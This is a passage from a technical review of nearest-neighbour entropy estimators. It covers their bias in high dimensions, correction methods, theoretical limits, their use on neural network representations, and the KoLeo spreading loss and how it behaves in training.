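How much bias a larger k adds depends on the dimension. Going from k = 1 to k = 5 raises the leading bias term by 48% in ten dimensions but by less than 1% in 512, where the balls are already about as large as they can be. Singh and Póczos derive the k that best balances bias and variance in their error bound. For smooth densities, this k grows like N^{3/5} in one dimension, N^{1/3} in two and N^{1/7} in three, which is roughly 63, 10 and 3 for a thousand points, ignoring constants. In four or more dimensions it does not grow with N, because the bias dominates. In Lombardi and Pant's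 simulations with their own variant of the estimator, the variance was high at k = 1 and 2 and roughly flat after that, and they recommend a k between 3 and 5.

All of this assumes independent samples, but successive readings from one sensor, or frames from one video, resemble each other. Gao, Hou and Lin (2026), in *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling*, studied the distance from a fixed location to its k-th nearest sample when dependence fades exponentially with the gap between observations. Dependence makes this distance less predictable, but the typical distance still scales as (k/N)^{1/s}, where s is the intrinsic dimension near that location, provided that k is at least a constant times log N. This result only partly applies to entropy estimation, because the estimator measures distances from the samples themselves rather than from a fixed location. A video frame's nearest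 neighbour may be the next frame, and such pairs lower the estimate.

### Corrected estimators

The known form of the bias suggests a way to cancel it. In four dimensions the leading bias at k = 2 is 1.5 times the leading bias at k = 1. The combination

3 · Ĥ(k = 1) − 2 · Ĥ(k = 2)

therefore removes it, since 3 − 2 · 1.5 = 0, and the weights still add up to one. The weighted estimator of Berrett and colleagues extends this idea to more values of k and more bias terms. In d dimensions it cancels ⌊d/4⌋ terms, where the brackets mean rounding down. What remains shrinks faster than the random scatter, so the estimator is efficient in any dimension. The price is a demand for smoothness, because the density must have, roughly speaking, more than d/2 well-behaved derivatives. For 512 coordinates that means 128 terms to cancel and more than 256 derivatives. The result is a statement about very large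 samples, and it gives little reason to expect an improvement on a batch of 256 vectors.

Delattre and Fournier instead cancel the bias by combining estimates from different sample sizes, using Richardson extrapolation. They split the data into two groups, one twice the size of the other. In four dimensions the smaller group's estimate has √2 times the leading bias of the larger group's, so taking 3.41 times the larger group's estimate minus 2.41 times the smaller group's cancels that bias. These large weights also raise the variance, by a factor of about 35 in four dimensions and 109 in seven, and Delattre and Fournier doubt that the method is worthwhile unless N is very large. Higher dimensions need more groups, each twice the size of the last. In 512 dimensions the method would need 129 groups and at least 2^129 − 1 samples, or about 7 × 10³⁸.

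Lombardi and Pant drop the assumption of constant density. They fit a Gaussian to the p nearest neighbours of each point, with p larger than k, and use it to estimate how much probability the ball contains. If the data form a thin sheet, the fitted Gaussian is thin too, so the empty part of the ball adds little to this probability. They compared this method with the plain estimator in 4 to 80 dimensions, using 10,000 samples with independent coordinates, k = 4 and p = 200, and repeated each test 1,000 times.

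| Distribution | Error of the plain estimator | Error with local Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 80 dimensions | About three times as large | Under 10% |
| Gamma, 4 to 80 dimensions | Up to 35% | Under 5% |
| Beta, 4 to 80 dimensions | About 150% | Under 20% |

The plain estimator did better on the Gaussian in low dimensions, where the chosen p was too small. The percentage errors are relative to the true entropy, which changes with the units of the data even though the absolute error does not. They can therefore rank the two methods on one distribution, but they cannot show that Beta data are harder than Gamma data. The local fit needs more neighbours than coordinates to give a full-rank covariance matrix, so a batch of 256 vectors with 512 coordinates is too small.

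The fourth approach transforms the data before estimating the entropy. Ao and Li train a normalising flow, a neural network that computes an invertible function, to make the samples approximately Gaussian. A fixed formula then maps them to a nearly uniform distribution on a unit cube. Ao and Li estimate the entropy there with the trimmed balls of the previous section, which give no bias on uniform data, and add a correction for how much the map stretched or squeezed the space around each point. Their bound on the bias still contains the slowly shrinking factor (k/N)^{1/d}, but multiplied by the steepness of the transformed density, which is small if the flow's output is close to Gaussian.

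The method was tested on time series of 10,000 steps, where it estimated the entropy rate, the uncertainty of the next value given the earlier ones. When the next value depended on the previous 15, the typical error was 1.15 nats, against 1.51 for the plain estimator. A variant that uses boxes with a different width for each coordinate did better even without the flow, at 0.98, and reached 0.68 with it. When only three earlier values mattered, the flow did not help, with errors of 0.029 and 0.027.

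In another test, Ao and Li looked for the five times to observe a simulated population of predators and prey that would give data with the highest entropy. The plain estimator had a typical error of 3.60 nats, compared with 0.73 and 0.48 for the two flow-based versions. Yet data from the times it selected had a true entropy of −1.65 nats, close to the −1.45 of the flow-based choice and far above the −2.73 of evenly spaced times. An estimator with large errors can still rank the options fairly well, because an error common to all of them does not change their order.

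High dimensions remain a problem in recent work. *Nonparametric Estimation of Joint Entropy via Partitioned Sample-Spacing* (2025), which extends the older gap-based methods to several dimensions, still lists large bias in high dimensions as the weakness of the plain estimator. It describes flows as highly accurate but demanding to train. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) compared nearest-neighbour estimators of the Kullback–Leibler divergence on correlated Gaussians, including a version with a bias correction, and all of them became less stable as the dimension grew. As a workaround, the paper tests an estimate that assumes independent coordinates, which reduces the problem to many one-dimensional ones. Because this estimate ignores correlations, it would not detect two coordinates rising and falling together, as happens in dimensional collapse.

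### Limits on every estimator

Part of the difficulty would remain with any estimator. *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate* reports a result by Han, Jiao and colleagues for Lipschitz densities (those whose slope stays below a fixed bound) on the unit cube. In two or more dimensions, the worst-case error of even the best possible estimator shrinks only like (N log N)^{−1/(d+1)}, a factor of 0.98 when N = d = 512. The weighted estimator can beat this rate only because it assumes a much smoother density.

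The limits are harsher without any assumption about the density. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) considers lower bounds on mutual information that hold with high probability for every possible distribution, and shows that no such bound computed from N samples can exceed a value of order ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the corresponding theorem for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two unknown distributions, where the limit is ln N. With 512 samples from each, the limit is 6.2 nats. Certifying a divergence of 100 nats would take about e^100, or 10⁴³, samples.

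The reason is that a sample can miss a small part of Q. Suppose the divergence from P to Q is very large, and replace Q with a mixture that draws from P one time in N and from Q otherwise. The divergence from P to the mixture is at most log N. Yet N draws from the mixture have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none from P, in which case they are indistinguishable from draws from Q. A bound that must hold in both cases therefore cannot guarantee a divergence greater than log N.

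These theorems concern guaranteed bounds, so an estimate can still be accurate when the density is smooth. A similar argument applies directly to differential entropy. Take 512 points drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, where the true entropy is 0. They could also have come from a distribution concentrated in a billion narrow spikes at random positions. The chance that any two of the 512 points share a spike is about one in 8,000, so samples from the two distributions would almost always look the same. But narrowing the spikes makes the entropy of the second distribution as low as one likes. Without an assumption about smoothness to rule out such spikes, no finite sample can prove that a distribution's entropy lies above any given value.

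## Can entropy be estimated on the representations a network learns?

Most of the guarantees above assume that the vectors have a density in the full d-dimensional space. The convergence proof in *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate*, for example, assumes both this and a finite true entropy. Representations inside a neural network usually satisfy neither assumption.

*Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (Butakov, Tolmachev et al., 2023) cites an estimate that the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, lie on a surface of only 12 or 13 dimensions, although each image has 784 pixels. A layer's output is a function of the image, and the functions that networks compute cannot increase the dimension of that surface. If the estimate is right, a layer with 512 outputs maps the images to a surface of at most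 13 dimensions. That surface has no volume in the 512-dimensional space, so the differential entropy there is minus infinity, whether or not the network's representations have collapsed.

Normalisation places the vectors on the unit sphere, which has 511 dimensions when the vectors have 512 coordinates. Tokarchuk, Bakker and Niculae (2025) point out in *Keep your distance* that the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator is "technically not applicable" on the sphere, although a loss built from it still spreads the vectors.

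The information that a representation Z carries about the input X is no easier to define. It equals h(Z) − h(Z | X), where h(Z | X) is the entropy of Z once the input is known. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the input determines Z exactly, h(Z | X) is minus infinity, and the information is infinite. Clapham and colleagues warn against confusing this case with that of a finite dataset, where the information is finite but of little use. With 50,000 distinct images, it is log 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, for every network that gives each image its own vector, however tightly the vectors are packed.

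### What the full-space formula returns

A computer will still produce a number. Suppose the data have intrinsic dimension s, and let h_s be their entropy measured per unit of s-dimensional area. Neighbour distances then follow the s-dimensional version of the estimator:

s · (mean log ρ) + log V_s + ψ(N) − ψ(k) ≈ h_s.

Solving for the mean log distance and putting it into the formula for d coordinates gives

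Ĥ_d ≈ (d/s)(h_s − log V_s) + log V_d − (d/s − 1)(ψ(N) − ψ(k)).

A standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, placed inside a 512-dimensional space without stretching, has an entropy of 28.4 nats within those 20 dimensions. If the formula with d = 20 recovers that value exactly from 1,000 samples with k = 1, the mean log nearest-neighbour distance is 1.23, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.4. With d = 512, the formula gives −238 nats for the same distances.

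The 512-dimensional estimate depends on the sample size as much as on the data. Since d/s is 25.6, every doubling of N lowers it by 24.6 · log 2, or 17 nats. As N grows, it tends to minus infinity, the correct 512-dimensional entropy for data on a lower-dimensional surface. Doubling the length of every vector raises the entropy within the surface by 13.9 nats and the 512-dimensional estimate by 355.

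Real representations lie near a surface rather than exactly on it, so their entropy is finite, but that does not make it measurable. If we add independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each of the other 492 directions, the true entropy in the full space becomes −1,539 nats. The noise hardly changes the distance between neighbours, so the estimate stays near −236. Neighbours would have to be about 0.3 apart before the noise mattered, and with 20 wide directions that takes more than 10²³ samples. In their work on neighbour distances, Gao and colleagues make the general point that full-dimensional noise can raise the intrinsic dimension to d at small enough radii. The intrinsic dimension of real data therefore depends on the distance at which one measures it, and the sample size determines that distance.

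### Measuring entropy within the surface

The most direct fix is to replace d with s. Nilsson and Kleijn (2007), in *On the Estimation of Differential Entropy From Data Located on Embedded Manifolds*, extended the nearest-neighbour estimator in this way, proved that its mean squared error tends to zero as the sample grows, and tested it on known surfaces and on speech. The user need not know s beforehand, because the first formula above has only two unknowns, s and h_s, and measuring the mean log distance at two sample sizes determines both. The mean log distance falls by 1/s for each unit increase in ψ(N), so in the 20-dimensional example ten times as many points bring neighbours 11% closer. The earlier version of the method, in Nilsson and Kleijn's (2004) *Shannon entropy estimation based on high-rate quantization theory*, also estimates s and h_s together.

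*Mutual information and the speech signal* (Nilsson and Kleijn, 2007) reports that the low intrinsic dimension of speech data, when ignored, significantly distorted estimates of mutual information. *Bias-Compensated Estimator for Intrinsic Dimension and Differential Entropy* (Montalvão, Canuto and Miranda, 2020) argues that dimension and entropy each help to interpret the other, and that both should be measured at several distances.

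A small mistake in s can have little effect on the estimate. With s = 19, the example gives 27.7 nats instead of 28.4. The gap is small partly because of the scale of the vectors. The error grows with the log of the distances between them, so if every vector were a hundred times longer, the gap would be 5.2 nats.

A larger difficulty arises when two layers have different intrinsic dimensions, because their entropies are in different units, like a length and an area. A standard Gaussian has an entropy of 4.26 nats in three dimensions and 7.09 in five. Scaling both distributions down by a factor of ten changes these values to −2.65 and −4.42, which reverses their order.

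Gao and colleagues tested the repair under favourable conditions. They generated Gaussian data with s = 1, 3 or 5 dimensions, where the true entropies are 1.42, 4.26 and 7.09 nats, and mapped them into 20 coordinates, preserving all distances. Successive samples were independent or had a correlation of 0.3 or 0.6. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, to reduce the 20 coordinates to five, and kept the top s of these.

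Over 1,000 repetitions, the nearest-neighbour estimate on these s coordinates moved towards the true entropy as the sample grew, and it matched the estimate from the original s-dimensional data to numerical precision. For comparison, applying the 20-dimensional formula to the case s = 1, with 1,000 independent samples and k = 2, would give about −112 nats.

The two estimates agree because of how the experiment was designed. The map had no noise and the surface was flat, so PCA recovered every distance, and Gao and colleagues supplied the dimension s themselves. They say that this does not guarantee agreement for learned representations. When they instead estimated the dimension from how quickly probability accumulates around a point, they got 2.84 for a true dimension of 3 and between 4.81 and 4.85 for a true dimension of 5.

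For unit vectors the surface is known exactly. Li, Mnatsakanov and Andrew (2011), in *k-Nearest Neighbor Based Consistent Entropy Estimation for Hyperspherical Distributions*, measure the angle φ_i from each vector to its k-th nearest neighbour and replace the volume of a ball with the area S(φ_i) of the cap that the angle sweeps out:

Ĥ = (1/N) Σ log S(φ_i) + log N − ψ(k).

On a circle the cap is an arc of length 2φ, and on an ordinary sphere its area is 2π(1 − cos φ). Li and colleagues prove that the estimate converges for any fixed k under mild conditions on the density. They ran 10,000 simulations at each setting, with vectors of 3 and 10 coordinates and samples of 100 to 1,000. The bias was very small for uniformly distributed vectors, but it could grow with k for vectors that cluster around one direction.

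The bias is small for uniform vectors because the density is constant and the sphere has no edge, so the estimator's assumption holds exactly in any dimension. (Only the use of log N in place of ψ(N) leaves a trace.) The curvature of the cap matters a great deal, however. Among 256 random unit vectors with 512 coordinates, a typical vector is about 83 degrees from its nearest neighbour, so the cap is nearly a hemisphere. The formulas then give:

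| Formula | Average estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| Cap area | −868 |
| Flat ball, d = 511 | −723 |
| Flat ball, d = 512 | −725 |

The true value is −868, so correcting the dimension without correcting the area does not improve the estimate here. The cap formula also does not help when the data fill only 20 of the sphere's 511 dimensions, because it would still multiply the log distances by far too large a number.

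### Adding noise

Another repair changes the vectors. Kappiyath and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate, which gives the result a density in the full space even when the original vectors lie on a surface. They call its entropy the smoothed entropy and maximise it during training, though without ever computing its value. As a measurement it has a convenient interpretation. Subtracting the entropy of the noise alone leaves the information that the noisy vector carries about the input, which is now finite:

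I = h(Z + σε) − (d/2) log(2πeσ²),

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. For the 20-dimensional Gaussian in 512 coordinates, the result depends on σ as follows.

| σ | Smoothed entropy (nats) | Smoothed entropy after complete collapse | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 733 | 726 | 7 |
| 0.1 | −406 | −452 | 46 |
| 0.01 | −1,539 | −1,631 | 92 |

Complete collapse now has a finite value, which is a natural zero point. But the information depends on the researcher's choice of σ, because the noise hides any difference between vectors that is much smaller than σ. Two networks can be compared only at the same σ and the same scale. For small σ, each tenfold reduction in σ adds 20 · log 10 = 46 nats, so the rate of increase can again be used to estimate the intrinsic dimension.

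Adding noise makes the entropy well defined, but it is still hard to estimate. With σ = 0.1, noise alone would put two identical vectors about 3.2 apart, almost as far as the nearest neighbours were before noise was added. The noisy cloud fills all 512 dimensions at the distances the estimator uses, so the biases of high dimension return. Butakov and colleagues cite proofs that the number of samples any entropy estimator needs for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension.

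Because the noise distribution is known, the entropy can also be estimated without neighbours, by placing a Gaussian of width σ on each of the N sample vectors and computing the entropy of the mixture. This estimate has a ceiling too, because the mixture's entropy exceeds that of the noise by at most log N. One can learn at most which of the N Gaussians a noisy vector came from. With 512 vectors the estimated information can't exceed 6.2 nats, while the true value at σ = 0.1 is 46 nats, which would take about 10²⁰ vectors to reach.

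### Compressing first

Butakov and colleagues compress each vector to a few numbers before estimating entropy. They use PCA or an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a short code.

This works for mutual information because a smooth one-to-one map of a surface leaves it unchanged. Such a map does change entropy, by the average log of the factor by which it stretches area. An autoencoder that made its 20-number codes ten times larger would add 46 nats to the entropy without changing the representation. The entropy estimated after compression by an autoencoder therefore describes the code rather than the representation. PCA avoids this problem when the surface is flat, because it only rotates the data and drops directions in which nothing varies.

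Butakov and colleagues prove that the linear compression with the lowest squared reconstruction error can destroy any amount of information. For example, if a representation has a high-variance coordinate unrelated to the label and a low-variance coordinate that determines it, PCA with one component keeps only the first, and the estimated information about the label falls to zero.

To test their method, Butakov and colleagues generated pairs of images whose mutual information they knew by construction. The images were 16 or 32 pixels on a side and showed either blurred spots, described by two numbers, or rectangles, described by four. With 5,000 samples, all four classical estimators they tried failed completely on the raw pixels. After compression, the weighted Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator did better than the plain version, two kernel density methods, and MINE, a neural estimator that was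 given the uncompressed images.

Much of this success came from the codes' low dimension. The joint code for a pair of images had only four or eight numbers, so the weighted estimator had only one or two bias terms to cancel.

### A different winner

In 2026, Clapham and colleagues instead preferred a matrix-based estimator for its balance of computational demands and stability. They needed to estimate the entropy of single autoencoder coordinates from batches of 64 values, and compared the matrix-based method with a histogram, the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator and a fitted mixture of Gaussians. The test data were one-dimensional, a blend of a narrow and a wide bell curve whose proportions changed while the total variance stayed fixed.

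The matrix-based method computes a similarity between every pair of samples, arranges the N² similarities in a matrix scaled so that its diagonal sums to one, and calculates an entropy from the eigenvalues, without estimating a density. If all samples are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is 0. If no two samples are similar, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the entropy is log N, or 4.16 nats for a batch of 64. Duplicate samples, which break the nearest-neighbour estimate at k = 1, cause no problem for this method.

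The matrix-based estimate is stable because it measures something other than differential entropy. Clapham and colleagues describe the method as approximating differential entropy, but its values never fall below zero. To see what a dead coordinate looks like, they applied it 5,000 times to controls that carried no information and had a standard deviation of 0.0062. The average was 0.0005 nats, whereas a Gaussian that narrow has a differential entropy of −3.66 nats. The matrix-based estimate is closer to a count of distinguishable values, and the width of the similarity function determines which values count as distinct.

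Clapham and colleagues use the estimates only to rank and separate coordinates, and such a count is well suited to that. Their comparison provides little evidence about vectors of 512 coordinates, and it doesn't conflict with the result of Butakov and colleagues, who needed accurate differences between entropies and had 5,000 samples. Measuring controls, as Clapham and colleagues do, is useful with any estimator because it shows what value to expect from a collapsed representation.

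### Do networks compress what they learn?

The choice of estimator has shaped a well-known dispute. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much information a layer carries about the input and about the label, and proposed that training has two phases. Both quantities rise during the fitting phase, then the information about the input falls during the compression phase while the information about the label keeps rising. They conjectured that this compression explains why networks perform well on new examples.

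They measured information by binning, dividing each unit's range of outputs into intervals and treating outputs in the same interval as equal. Butakov and colleagues report that the estimates were highly sensitive to bin size. For example, suppose a unit's output lies between −1 and 1, and the unit receives 1,000 different inputs. Early in training, the outputs spread evenly over 30 bins, so their entropy is log 30, or 3.4 nats. Later, half of them lie within 0.001 of −1 and half within 0.001 of 1, so they occupy two bins and their entropy is log 2, or 0.7 nats.

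The estimated information about the input has fallen by 2.7 nats. But if the 1,000 outputs are still all different, the exact information has stayed at log 1,000 = 6.9 nats. With a billion bins, nearly every output would have its own bin, and the estimate would show no compression. The fall in the coarse-bin estimate correctly reflects that the outputs bunched together at that resolution, but it doesn't measure a loss of information.

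A unit's activation function determines whether its output is bounded and can pile up at the ends of its range. Butakov and colleagues therefore list the choice of activation function among the disputed explanations, along with poor estimators and other implementation details.

Butakov and colleagues re-examined the question with a five-layer network trained on MNIST, whose activation function does not level off. They added slight random noise after each layer to keep the information finite, reduced each image and each layer's output to four numbers, and applied the weighted nearest-neighbour estimator. They found no clear large-scale compression phase. Information about the input rose and fell several times, and the number of phases seemed to differ between layers. The first switch from fitting to compression coincided with a faster fall in the loss, though they say this observation needs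 more evidence.

Their result weakens the case for two universal phases but does not settle the question. The images vary in about 12 directions and the compression kept only four numbers, so some of the rises and falls may reflect information moving into or out of the part it discarded.

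## How does the estimate become a training loss, and what does the loss do to each vector?

A training loss has an easier task than a measurement. It only has to move the vectors in a useful direction, and its value can be far from the true entropy. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Spreading Vectors for Similarity Search*, turned the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator into such a loss. For a batch of n vectors and k = 1, the estimator is (d/n) Σ log ρ_i plus terms that depend only on n and d. Those terms don't change when the vectors move, so they have no effect on training, and the factor d only rescales the rest. Dropping both and reversing the sign gives the KoLeo loss:

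L_KoLeo = −(1/n) Σ log min_{j≠i} ‖x_i − x_j‖.

The loss is low when every vector is far from its nearest neighbour in the batch.

### The experiment in similarity search

Similarity search finds the items in a database that lie closest to a query. To hold a billion vectors in memory, engineers replace each one with a short code, say 64 bits, that stands for one of a fixed set of points. If the points are evenly spaced but the data are clustered, many codes go unused. The usual remedy is to fit the points to the data. Sablayrolles and colleagues instead trained a small network to spread the data over the unit sphere, so that evenly spaced points would represent the data well.

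The network f had three layers and divided its output by its length. Its loss was

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖ − ‖f(x) − f(x⁻)‖) + λ · L_KoLeo.

The first part is a triplet loss, which preserves neighbourhoods. The positive x⁺ is one of the ten nearest neighbours of x in the original data, and the negative x⁻ is the input whose output is the fiftieth nearest to f(x). The loss is positive when f(x⁺) is farther from f(x) than f(x⁻) is. Complete collapse makes both distances zero and so gives zero loss, which is why researchers usually require f(x⁺) to be closer by some margin. Sablayrolles and colleagues left the margin out because the KoLeo term made it unnecessary. With a very large λ, the outputs would cover the sphere evenly, but the neighbourhoods would be lost.

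The best λ fell from 0.05 for outputs with 16 coordinates to 0.005 for outputs with 40. Because the loss omits the factor d, keeping the weight per nat of entropy fixed would have required λ to rise with d. The wider outputs therefore needed a much smaller weight on entropy.

One measure of evenness is how often the distance from one point to its nearest neighbour exceeds the distance from another point to its hundredth-nearest. This happens half the time in a very uneven space and almost never in a uniform one. It happened 20.8% of the time for the original vectors and 5.0% after the network. Searching with one distance threshold for all queries is also easier in an even space. To find 80% of the true nearest neighbours, such a search had to return 700 results per query in the original space and 200 in the new one.

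On a million image vectors with 64-bit codes, the true nearest neighbour was among the top ten results for 66.9% of queries. OPQ, an established method that fits its codes to the data, reached 50.3%. The figure fell to 42.5% when Sablayrolles and colleagues replaced their network with PCA and kept the same fixed points. That change removed the triplet loss as well as the entropy term, so the comparison doesn't show how much the entropy term contributed.

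### Fixing the scale

Like entropy itself, the KoLeo loss can improve without limit if the network just lengthens its vectors. Sablayrolles and colleagues prevented this by normalising the vectors first. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues kept that step in *DINOv2* (2023) when they added the loss to a self-supervised image model.

Batch normalisation can also fix the scale, by shifting and rescaling each coordinate to mean zero and variance one within the batch. Ghose, Rashwan and Poupart (2020) used it in *Batch norm with entropic regularization turns deterministic autoencoders into generative models* to build an autoencoder that can generate new images from random codes, which requires knowing how the codes are distributed. With the mean and variance fixed, raising the entropy drives the codes towards a standard Gaussian, which is easy to sample from. Their loss is the reconstruction error minus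 β times the nearest-neighbour entropy estimate. Batch normalisation alone gave passable images, but good ones needed the entropy term as well.

In *Sourcerer*, Vetter, Moss and colleagues (2024) instead confined the vectors to a box. The vectors were parameters of scientific simulators, and they looked for the most spread-out set that still reproduced the observed data.

### The push on each vector

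Training moves each vector against the gradient of the loss, and it helps to think of this as a force. Let j be the nearest neighbour of vector i. The term −(1/n) log ‖x_i − x_j‖ falls fastest when x_i moves directly away from x_j, and its gradient has length 1/(nρ_i), where ρ_i is the distance between them. The same term pushes x_j the opposite way just as hard. A vector also receives a push from every other vector whose nearest neighbour it is. The total force on x_i is

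F_i = (1/n) [ (x_i − x_j)/ρ_i² + Σ (x_i − x_m)/ρ_m² ],

where the sum runs over all vectors m that have x_i as their nearest neighbour. Nothing else in the batch exerts any force on x_i.

The five points on a line from the earlier example show how this works:

| Point | Push from its own nearest neighbour | Pushes from points whose nearest neighbour it is | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.33 left | 1.33 left | 2.67 left |
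| 0.25 | 1.33 right | 1.33 right | 2.67 right |
| 0.50 | 2.00 left | 2.00 left | 4.00 left |
| 0.60 | 2.00 right | 2.00 right, 0.67 left | 3.33 right |
| 0.90 | 0.67 right | none | 0.67 right |

The forces sum to zero because every push on one point comes with an equal and opposite push on another. The points 0.25 and 0.50 move towards each other because neither is the other's nearest neighbour. They keep approaching until one becomes the other's nearest neighbour, and then the push reverses.

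On the unit sphere, only the part of the force along the surface matters. Tokarchuk and colleagues project the gradient onto the tangent plane at x_i. Normalising the vectors inside the network has the same effect by the chain rule, and it also divides the force by the length of the original vector, so longer vectors turn more slowly. For two unit vectors at distance ρ, the part along the surface has magnitude √(1 − ρ²/4)/(nρ).

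| Distance ρ | Angle | n × full force | n × force along the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1.32 | 83° | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 1.41 | 90° | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 180° | 0.5 | 0 |

Among 256 random unit vectors with 512 coordinates, a typical vector is 1.32 from its nearest neighbour. A near-duplicate at distance 0.01 gets a push about 175 times as strong as a typical vector does. This is because the loss depends on the logarithm of the distance, so moving a vector from 0.01 to 0.02 away from its neighbour lowers the loss as much as moving it from 0.7 to 1.4. Well-separated vectors still get a weak push, whereas the repulsion loss in *Hypersolid* (2026) has no gradient for pairs below a set similarity.

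The weight λ sets the distance at which this push balances the rest of the training objective. Suppose the other losses pull two mutual nearest neighbours together with a force of c/n on each. The KoLeo term pushes each vector back with a force of 2λ/(nρ), where ρ is the distance between them, because each vector gets one push from its own term in the loss and one from its neighbour's. The forces balance at ρ = 2λ/c, so doubling λ doubles the distance at which the pair settles, as long as the pair is close together.

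Because the push is local, it separates close pairs better than it spreads a whole cloud. Tokarchuk and colleagues tested this on 20,000 unit vectors of 64 coordinates, trained for 5,000 steps in batches of 512. When the vectors started in a tight clump, an all-pairs repulsion loss and a method that spaces vectors along great circles worked best. When the vectors started spread uniformly, only the losses based on nearest neighbours, including KoLeo, increased the smallest distance between any two vectors.

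The loss also acts only within a batch. Two particular images in a dataset of a million share a random batch of 256 about once in 15 million steps, so the loss hardly ever separates a specific pair of duplicates. It mostly thins out regions where many representations lie, since two images from such a region will often land in the same batch. Some implementations search an even smaller set, such as *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026), a model for radar images, which searches for neighbours only among the images on the same processor.

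### Identical vectors and the code

Identical vectors make the loss infinite, as they do the estimate, and no direction leads away from the neighbour. Programs avoid the infinity with a small constant ε. The steps below follow galilai-group's *Source code for stable_pretraining.methods.dinov3*, an open implementation:

```
input: vectors z_1, …, z_n and a small constant ε = 10⁻⁸

for each i:
    x_i ← z_i / ‖z_i‖                     # length one
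for each i:
    s_i ← largest x_i · x_j over j ≠ i    # nearest neighbour
    ρ_i ← √ max(2 − 2·s_i, ε)             # its distance
loss ← −(1/n) · Σ log ρ_i
```

For unit vectors, ‖x_i − x_j‖² = 2 − 2 x_i · x_j, so the neighbour with the largest dot product is the closest. The code therefore compares dot products, all of which come from one matrix multiplication.

The constant ε applies to the squared distance, so the smallest distance the program can return is 10⁻⁴, and an identical pair adds 9.2/n to the loss for each of its two vectors. But once the maximum replaces 2 − 2s with ε, the result no longer depends on the vectors and the gradient is zero, so identical vectors raise the loss but do not push each other apart. The time-series model in *UTICA* (2026) adds ε to the distance itself, which raises the penalty to 18.4/n per vector but still gives no direction for separating them. Vetter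 and colleagues leave zero distances out of the sum.

If a network gives exactly the same vector for every input, the KoLeo gradient is therefore zero, and the loss cannot undo the collapse. The loss works against collapse before that point, because its push on the vectors grows without limit as they approach one another. Rounding also limits this protection. In single precision, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the program cannot resolve distances much below 0.0003. In half precision, which many programs use to save memory, the smallest distance it can resolve is about 0.03.

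Ties are a milder problem. If a vector has two equally close neighbours, the loss has no single gradient, but Tokarchuk and colleagues note that a program can pick either neighbour.

### How low the loss can go

The lowest possible loss follows from a short argument. For n unit vectors, the squared distances between all pairs add up to n² − ‖Σ x_i‖², which is at most n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the average squared distance is at most 2n/(n − 1). A vector's nearest neighbour is never farther away than its average neighbour, and an average of logs is never greater than the log of the average. Together these facts give

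L_KoLeo ≥ −½ log(2n/(n − 1)).

The two sides are equal only if every pair of vectors is √(2n/(n − 1)) apart. The vectors then form a regular simplex, the shape that class means take in neural collapse, which is possible when n ≤ d + 1. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model with 4,096-coordinate representations and a KoLeo term that covers groups of only 16 images. The loss for such a group is lowest, at about −0.38, when all distances equal 1.46.

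More than d + 1 vectors cannot form a simplex. Finding the arrangement with the largest minimum distance is the Tammes problem, which mathematicians have solved only for small cases. In one of these, 24 points on an ordinary sphere, Tokarchuk and colleagues found that KoLeo and the closely related losses that maximise the average nearest-neighbour distance came nearest to the known solution.

A network can't reach −0.38 on every batch either, because the same network has to embed all the images and each batch is a random sample of them. The average squared distance between two independent draws with mean vector μ is 2 − 2‖μ‖², which is at most 2. By the same argument as before, the loss averaged over random batches cannot go below −½ log 2, or about −0.35, for any distribution.

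Uniformly scattered vectors come very close to this bound if they fill enough directions. The table gives the approximate loss for unit vectors that are uniform within a subspace:

| Directions filled | Loss, groups of 16 | Loss, batches of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| 512 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| 4,096 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

In groups of 16, the KoLeo loss of a network that used only 100 of its 4,096 directions would be just 0.08 higher than that of one that used them all. *DINOv3* gives this loss a weight of 0.1, so the total loss would differ by 0.008. A single pair of near-duplicates at distance 0.01 raises the KoLeo loss of a group of 16 by 0.62. The loss therefore penalises near-duplicates strongly but dimensional collapse only weakly. Larger batches make it moderately more sensitive to the number of directions used.

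A low loss guarantees a large average distance between nearest neighbours, because exp(−L_KoLeo) is the geometric mean of these distances, which never exceeds the ordinary mean. A loss of −0.3 means the average is at least 1.35. Tokarchuk and colleagues give this bound in a chain of inequalities that also includes the smallest distance in the batch, but the inequality involving the smallest distance is reversed. In a batch of 256, a pair at distance 0.01 raises the loss by only 0.04, so a low loss guarantees little about the closest pair.

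### Whether the estimator's bias matters

As earlier sections showed, the estimate can be wrong by hundreds of nats for a wide layer. Ghose and colleagues argue that this is harmless for training when the bias stays roughly constant. If the estimate is h + b, where h is the true entropy and b the bias, training follows the gradient of the sum, so b has no effect if it doesn't change when the vectors move. The bias must be level in the directions training could have taken as well as along the path it does take, because a slope in those other directions would push the vectors off course.

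When the vectors lie on a surface with only s dimensions, the formula for d dimensions gives a meaningless entropy. This error doesn't affect the KoLeo loss, which contains only the average log nearest-neighbour distance, a term that the correct formula for s dimensions also uses. As long as s stays fixed, lowering the loss raises the estimated entropy within the surface, even if s is unknown. The bias also stays constant when the whole cloud of vectors shifts, rotates or changes size.

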